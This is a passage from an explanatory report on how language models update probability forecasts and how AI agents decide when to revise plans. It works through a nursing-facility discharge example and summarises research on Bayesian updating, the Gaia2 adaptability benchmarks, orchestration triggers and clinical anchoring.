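
Both methods need someone to calculate the correct posterior. If nobody can, a developer can train the model on actual outcomes, using a score such as the Brier score, which gives a forecaster the best expected result when it reports its actual probability estimate. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 this way on whether each biological hypothesis turned out to be supported. The model's updates went from about eight times too large to nearly the right size.

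A second version, trained with a related score to output a number directly, had the best overall accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.177. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. But the second version's updates were still more than twice as large as the outcomes justified, so a developer who chose a model by its overall score would have picked the one that updates worse.

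This training depends heavily on similar past cases. When the team trained the number-output version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 26% to 70% of the fully trained model's performance. Its probabilities stayed reasonable on average, but it was much worse at separating likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. A length-of-stay model trained in one facility could lose accuracy in another for the same reason.

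### Calculating the posterior outside the model

A language model can instead supply likelihood ratios to ordinary software, which then applies Bayes' rule. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this on questions about future events, such as elections and stock prices. After each web search, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer turned out to be yes, and separately if it turned out to be no. With r₁ and r₀ as the two ratings, the software calculated

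λ = log[(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

new log odds = prior log odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

Each λ stands in for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The tempering term α, usually below 1, reduces the weight of all the evidence to account for overlapping findings.

In the pneumonia example, no single tempering setting gives the correct forecast both for patients with pneumonia alone and for those who also have low oxygen. Pneumonia has a likelihood ratio of 3 and low oxygen has 2.5, but the patients' records support a combined ratio of only 4.5, rather than their product, 7.5. Setting α to 0.75 gives the correct forecast of 60% for a patient with both, but it also lowers the forecast for a patient with pneumonia alone from the correct 50% to 43%.

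In Murphy's test, explicit Bayesian updating did worse than letting the language model revise the probability itself. On 80 questions, the best explicit version had a Brier score of about 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the model's own updates and 0.136 for the prior alone. Murphy chose α using the same 80 questions, which should have favored the explicit method.

The ratings probably explain much of the gap. Even the most extreme pair, 10 and 0, gives a likelihood ratio of only 21, and the best α of 0.35 shrinks that to 2.9. A search result that settled the question would move a 50% forecast only to 74%. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio worked even worse, because its answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

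### Keeping a written belief

Murphy's main system, BLF, has the model keep a note of its belief and revise the whole note after every search. The note contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions.

The results use the Brier index, a rescaled Brier score on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Keeping a written belief raised the index from 70.2 to 73.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 70.3 to 72.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.4, the index fell from 71.2 to 70.8, a drop that could be due to chance.

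Most of the gain for the Gemini models came from questions that had a prediction-market price, which the prompt supplied as a starting point. Repeating the market price scored 81.5 on those questions. All three models scored lower than that without a written belief, so their searching seems to have made a good prior worse. Both Gemini models beat the market price when they had a written belief. Murphy doesn't know why the written belief helped, but one plausible reason is that it kept the model focused on the prior.

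The note may even replace the older search history. In a small comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.1 with only the latest note and search results and 72.7 with the full history, though the difference could be due to chance. Shorter records would let the model process long cases with less computation, but the coin experiments suggest that a summary without counts could make it too quick or too slow to respond to the next finding.

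Writing down its belief doesn't guarantee that a model uses evidence promptly. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the forecast stayed at 65% through seven rounds of searching, although the model had found signs that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to redraw. The forecast fell to 28% only when the model submitted its final answer, with no new search result. The site did not add the name in time.

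### When nobody knows the likelihoods

A model that solves the protein problem can be trusted to combine a 25% prior with a likelihood ratio of 3 and get 50%, but it may not correctly estimate that the ratio for pneumonia is 3. For most real patients, estimating the ratio is harder than doing the arithmetic. If the model uses a ratio of 2, it will get 40% even with correct arithmetic, and if it uses 6, it will get 67%.

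A facility can find out why a model's forecasts are wrong by giving it the same past cases with and without likelihood ratios from the facility's records. If the forecasts are wrong both ways, the model is combining the numbers badly, and reasoning or code should help. If they are wrong only without the ratios, the model is misjudging the evidence, and the facility should keep supplying the ratios.

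The ratios in Murphy's test came from a language model's ratings of web pages, so the result is weak evidence against calculating the posterior outside the model when the ratios come from counted patients. When there are only a few common events and the records are good, ordinary software can do the calculation, and the language model is used to find the events in the notes. For rare events or unusual combinations, the model's own revision of the forecast may be the best available, but the facility has to check it against outcomes.

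In all of these tasks, the protein, the animal, the coin or the traveler's preferences also stay the same while the evidence accumulates, so old evidence remains as relevant as new evidence. In a nursing facility, pneumonia on day 9 changes the patient's condition and makes earlier evidence less relevant. A model that gives 64 old coin tosses full weight, which is correct if the coin is unchanged, would respond too slowly if someone had swapped the coin before the new tosses.

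## When an agent should revise its plan

Updating a forecast doesn't help a patient if the arrangements still follow the old one. This can easily happen with an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools such as email and a calendar. Suppose an agent is arranging the patient's discharge from the nursing facility. On day 5, when the forecast is a 17-day stay, it books a car for the morning of day 17 and a home visit from a nurse that afternoon. Both bookings depend on forecasts about the patient's condition. The car will be useful only if the patient is well enough to leave on day 17 and can sit up for the journey, and the single visit will be enough only if the patient doesn't need a nurse twice a day.

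Replanning means changing a plan already under way because its assumptions no longer hold. After each step, such as confirming the car, the agent has to compare the result and anything new in the patient's record with what the plan assumed. If nothing important has changed, it continues. If pneumonia on day 9 will only delay the discharge, the agent can repair the plan by moving both bookings. If the patient now has to go back to the hospital, new dates won't help and the agent has to make a new plan.

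The comparison is easy to skip because nothing forces the agent to make it. The transport company will confirm a car for day 17 whether or not the patient can travel, so the plan can fail even if every step succeeds.

### The decision to replan

Pneumonia makes the decision easy, because it raises the chance of a stay past day 20 to 50%. Weaker evidence is harder to judge. Suppose another patient has recovered well and is due home in two days, and the chance that the plan is invalid is only 2%. Replanning would cost 2 hours of staff time. Following an invalid plan would cost the equivalent of 40 hours, and replanning would remove that loss. The agent should therefore replan if

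P(plan is invalid) × 40 > 2

which means whenever the chance is above 5%.

Now the patient develops a slight fever, which is four times as common when a plan is invalid as when it is sound. This likelihood ratio of 4 raises the chance that the plan is invalid from 2% to 7.5%. Carrying on would lose 3 hours on average, so the agent should replan. An agent that treats the ratio as 2 estimates the chance at only 3.9% and carries on.

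That agent's forecast is off by less than 4 percentage points, but it makes the wrong decision because its forecast and the correct figure are on opposite sides of the threshold. An agent that took the ratio to be 3 would get 5.8% and still replan. An agent can also forecast correctly but make the wrong decision if it replans only when its plan will probably fail. At 7.5%, the plan will probably work, so that agent would carry on too.

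If replanning can remove only part of the loss, the threshold rises:

P(plan is invalid) > cost of replanning / (loss × share of the loss that replanning removes)

By the evening before the discharge, it may be too late to cancel the car or the nurse. If replanning would then save only half of the 40 hours, the threshold rises to 10%. A 7.5% chance after a fever would then be too low to justify a new plan, although it could have justified one the day before.

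An agent can often lose less time by checking whether its plan still works than by replanning or carrying on. Suppose a 12-minute call to the patient's nurse would settle the question. If there is a 7.5% chance that the plan no longer works, calling first loses about 0.35 hours on average, including any replanning, compared with 2 hours for replanning at once and 3 for carrying on. With these figures, calling is the best choice whenever that chance is between about 0.5% and 90%. The agent that misjudged the fever would also call, because its estimate of 3.9% is well within that range, so its mistake would do no harm.

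### Reconsidering rarely or often

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points from holes that appear and later vanish. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. The world kept changing while the agent planned, so planning took time it could have spent moving.

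Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on reviews that rarely changed their plans. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. Bold agents also had the advantage when planning took a lot of time, and cautious agents when it took little.

A rough formula shows the same trade-off for the discharge plan. If the agent reviews the plan every k days, then

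average daily cost = c/k + λLk/2

best interval = √(2c / λL)

where c is the cost of a review, λ is the daily chance that the plan becomes invalid, and L is the cost of each day spent following an invalid plan. The k/2 appears because a problem goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The formula assumes that a review always finds the problem and that the plan is unlikely to fail more than once between reviews.

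Suppose a review takes 2 hours, a plan has a 1% chance of becoming invalid each day, and each day spent on an invalid plan wastes 16 hours. Reviewing every 5 days minimizes the average time lost to reviews and invalid plans, at 0.8 hours a day. Daily reviews would use up more time than reviews every 20 days, with average losses of 2.1 and 1.7 hours a day. The best interval falls to 2.5 days if plans become invalid four times as often, and rises to 10 days if a review takes four times as long.

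This formula leaves out the harm done by replanning too often. A family that hears a new date every morning will stop arranging time off work, and a home-care agency may stop holding places for a facility that keeps moving its bookings. Some of these revisions to the plan would reflect only random noise in the forecast. Reviewing a plan often is less of a problem if the agent changes it only when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption.

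### What should trigger a review

Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan only when doing so would change it. It can't know that in advance, so it needs a signal that takes less work to check than reconsidering would.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Review the plan every five days | Urgent changes between reviews |
| Listed event | Review after pneumonia, a fall or a stroke | Events that nobody put on the list |
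| Violated assumption | Review if the patient can't sit up for the journey | Assumptions that nobody wrote down or checks |
| Expired forecast | Review on day 12 if the last forecast is from day 9 | Changes before the expiry date |

A list of trigger events is simple to program and can prompt a review within minutes, but it will be incomplete. Checking assumptions avoids some of this problem because the agent can respond to a patient being unable to sit up in a car without knowing whether the cause is pneumonia, a stroke or a bad reaction to a drug. Theories of agents have long used this idea. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) described an agent's commitment to a goal by specifying the conditions under which the agent can drop it. A discharge agent could similarly record, next to each booking, what has to remain true for the booking to make sense.

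Both of these triggers depend on somebody entering new information. If nobody updates the chart all weekend, no event appears and no assumption looks false. An expiry date makes the agent check even when nothing new has arrived. Unlike a fixed interval, the date can also depend on the patient. A forecast made on the first day of pneumonia might expire after a day, while one for a stable patient might last a week.

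For a nursing facility, an agent can sensibly revise its plan when a listed event occurs or a written assumption no longer holds, which lets it respond quickly. The plan should also have an expiry date in case both triggers fail, and the agent should check the record just before any step it can't undo.

### Agents whose tasks change midway

Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta first released in 2025, tests whether agents notice and respond to changes. The agents use a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). In the "Adaptability" tasks, something happens after the agent has started. For example, the agent arranges a property viewing with a friend and has to update the calendar if the friend replies with a different time. The "Time" tasks have deadlines. In one, the agent has to order a cab if no colleague has answered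 within three minutes. The clock keeps running while the model generates its response. A checker compares every action that changes something with the actions the task requires, and a single missing or wrong action fails the whole task.

In the original tests, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, averaging 48% over the five main categories, with 40.4% on Adaptability and 0% on Time. As of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entries newer than September 2025, so more recent scores have to come from elsewhere.

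The most recent large set of results comes from Apple. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores on all 800 main scenarios for 15 combinations of model and agent software. Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code had the best overall score, 62.8%, but no combination scored above 37.5% on Adaptability or 34.4% on Time. The best overall score has therefore risen by about 15 points since GPT-5's result, while Adaptability seems not to have changed.

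This comparison is rough because Jung and colleagues used different agent software and graded each run after it ended, whereas the original rules can end a run at the agent's first message to the user. They also did not test the strongest models available by late 2026.

A low Adaptability score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent ignored the change. In one scenario, the agent fills a shopping cart for a party and asks a friend to confirm. She replies that she wants only items under $13 and a party on Saturday. Claude Sonnet 5 removed three items, moved the party and checked out, but only 3 of the 15 combinations passed. The scenario requires 14 correct actions, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each one right would complete all 14 in only 49% of attempts, even if it always noticed the reply.

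The Time tasks show more clearly that, as in Tileworld, careful planning helped only when the agent had time for it. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time a model spent generating its answers, GPT-5's score at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%. When that time counted, GPT-5 did better at minimal effort, scoring 5.2%. But on tasks that simply required a long series of actions, it scored less than half as well at minimal effort as at high effort.

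### Comparing triggers in working agents

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of triggering a new plan when one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among worker agents. In the paper's own system, POrchestra, a worker can pause at any point and request changes to its own goal, tools, background information or step limit from the orchestrator. In the alternatives, the orchestrator checks every 5, 10 or 20 steps, or only when a worker finishes or hits an error.

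An orchestrator that waits for a worker to finish can respond to a change too late. If each worker runs for at least 30 steps and the change comes at a random point, the orchestrator has at most a 10% chance of responding within 3 steps, according to the paper's formula.

In one test, Feng and colleagues removed a worker's access to a tool partway through its task. Workers that could ask for help recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. With scheduled checks, shorter intervals improved recovery and reduced the delay but used more resources. On full Gaia2 tasks, frequent checks raised the Adaptability score but could lower overall success because they interrupted the work. Checking only after errors and finished subtasks missed changes that didn't cause an error.

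Losing a tool is unusually easy to notice because the next attempt to use it fails. A discharge agent can book a car without any such failure even when the patient's record shows pneumonia, so the agent would probably recover less than 92% of the time.

Even a worker that can ask for help may wait too long. In one example from the paper, a worker had to find Greenland's estimated 2020 population as listed on Wikipedia on January 1, 2021. It had only a search tool and a page reader, which kept returning newer figures. The worker took 26 actions before asking for a way to read old versions of the page. The orchestrator then let it run code, and it found the answer with its next action.

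On Gaia2's Adaptability tasks, POrchestra solved 14, 10 and 15 of 32 scenarios with three worker models. A simple agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last solved 7, 9 and 12 with the same models. But POrchestra always used Gemini 3 Flash as its orchestrator, so in two of the three comparisons it had a second model that the simple agent lacked. When Gemini 3 Flash was also the worker, POrchestra solved one more scenario than the simple agent.

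AutoAgents, a system that fixes its team of agents before starting, solved none of Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios with any of the three models. That fits the idea that a fixed team fails when the task changes. But AutoAgents also did badly on Gaia2's ordinary multi-step tasks, so its inability to adapt may not be the only reason it failed.

Asking for changes accounted for only 9% of POrchestra's cost per task in one set of Gaia2 runs. The total cost was 40% lower than for a system that could change course only between workers, mainly because POrchestra's workers needed less computation.

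### Clinical agents that keep a first diagnosis

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models revise a diagnosis as a case develops. The study gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds, which covered the first appointment, the first week in the hospital and long-term treatment planning. In each round, the model could request information one item at a time before giving a diagnosis.

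Of the models' 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first impression.

The 66% probably overstates the problem, because the third round required a much more specific diagnosis. Of the 307 correct first diagnoses, 156 (51%) were no longer fully correct by the third round. In one case, many models first diagnosed a myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disease that can turn into leukemia, and later correctly changed it to acute myeloid leukemia. They lost marks for not giving the full subtype, so the study counted a successful revision as a decline.

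A model's first answer also had a limited effect on its last one. Models that began with a correct diagnosis ended with a correct one 49% of the time, compared with 34% for those that didn't. Some of that 15-point gap must come from easier cases and better models. A more direct test would be to count how often a model changed its diagnosis when the new findings contradicted it.

The clearer failure is that models looked for less evidence in later rounds. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they often missed the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher. A discharge agent could fail in the same way if it reads the whole chart when it makes the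 plan and then rarely checks it again.

Models varied widely in how often they corrected their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initially wrong or partly right diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. A convincing explanation was not a reliable sign of a correct diagnosis. In the study, 91% of the graded written reasoning counted as high quality on a clinical reasoning scale, but the best model's overall accuracy was only 68%.

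### Updating a belief without acting on it

An agent can also update its forecast but fail to change its plan. It might estimate a 50% chance that a stay will last past day 20 but leave the car booked for day 17. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separates this failure from a failure to update, using three games with hidden information. In the simplest game, a model plays many rounds against an opponent who chooses between two actions with fixed probabilities. The model has to estimate those probabilities from past rounds and choose the best action in response.

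Sobotka and colleagues prompted each model to estimate the hidden information. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate the same information from the model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated ones in four of five tests.

The models had trouble with updating as well as acting. Early in the repeated game, the estimates a probe read from Llama 3.1 70B's internal activity changed by about the right amount after each round, but later they changed too little. Even so, in about 95% of games, choosing the best action for the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. For Llama, it would have captured 96% of the improvement still available.

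The probe learned from the correct answers, so it may extract information that the model doesn't use as a belief. But acting on the models' stated beliefs would also have improved their play. This result is more useful to a nursing facility, which can ask an agent for a forecast but usually can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity.

The test may exaggerate the problem for newer agents. The main experiments used open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, and the prompt for the repeated game required them to reply with only one letter. A model that can write out the payoffs before choosing might do better.

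When Sobotka and colleagues put the probe's estimate of the model's belief in the prompt, the model's actions changed considerably, but its payoffs did not consistently improve. For a discharge plan with known costs, it would be safer to have the agent estimate the chance that the plan is invalid and have ordinary software start a review whenever that chance exceeds 5%.

### Testing an agent with an inserted event

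A developer can test a discharge agent on a simulated patient by inserting an event, such as pneumonia, at a known step. Control runs use the same patient and starting plan without the event. The main measures are:

- **Detection:** how often the agent recognizes that the plan may no longer work.
- **Delay:** how many steps or hours pass between the event's appearance in the record and the change of plan. Leaving out runs in which the agent never reacts would make it look faster than it is.
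- **Quality of the new plan:** whether every booking fits the patient's new condition. An agent that moves the car but forgets the nurse has noticed the pneumonia and still left a broken plan.
- **Needless changes:** how often the agent changes the plan in control runs.

Some control runs should include a harmless event, such as a routine blood test with a normal result. Otherwise, an agent that replans after every new message would look perfect. The developer should also vary when events arrive, because one in the middle of a booking may be harder to handle than one that arrives while the agent is idle. In Jung and colleagues' Gaia2 runs, 36% of notifications reached Claude Code while it was partway through a series of actions.

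The developer needs the agent's forecast before and after the event to tell a failure to update from a failure to act. Asking for it during the run could prompt the agent to reconsider, so the developer can save the agent's state, ask a copy for its forecast and let the original continue. If the copy gives a higher risk but the original keeps the old bookings, the agent has updated its forecast without acting on it. If the copy gives the old forecast, the developer can then check whether the agent opened the part of the record that mentions the pneumonia.

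Each test needs many runs because the same agent can behave differently each time. If an agent makes no needless changes in 20 control runs, its true rate of needless changes could still be as high as about 14%.

Detection and needless changes have to be judged together. If d is the share of invalid plans that the agent replaces, f is the share of sound plans that it changes needlessly, and q is the share of plans that become invalid, then with the earlier costs

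average cost = q × [2d + 40(1 − d)] + (1 − q) × 2f

The table compares two invented agents with a third that never replans. It assumes that every new plan works and that the agents react in time.

| Agent | Replaces invalid plans | Changes sound plans | Cost if 2% become invalid | Cost if 5% do | Cost if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% | 10% | 0.54 hours | 1.05 hours | 1.90 hours |
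| Cautious | 90% | 40% | 0.90 hours | 1.05 hours | 1.30 hours |
| Never replans | 0% | 0% | 0.80 hours | 2.00 hours | 4.00 hours |

The cautious agent catches far more invalid plans, but when only 2% of plans fail, it costs more than never replanning. Before choosing between such agents, a facility should check its records for how often its discharge plans fail.
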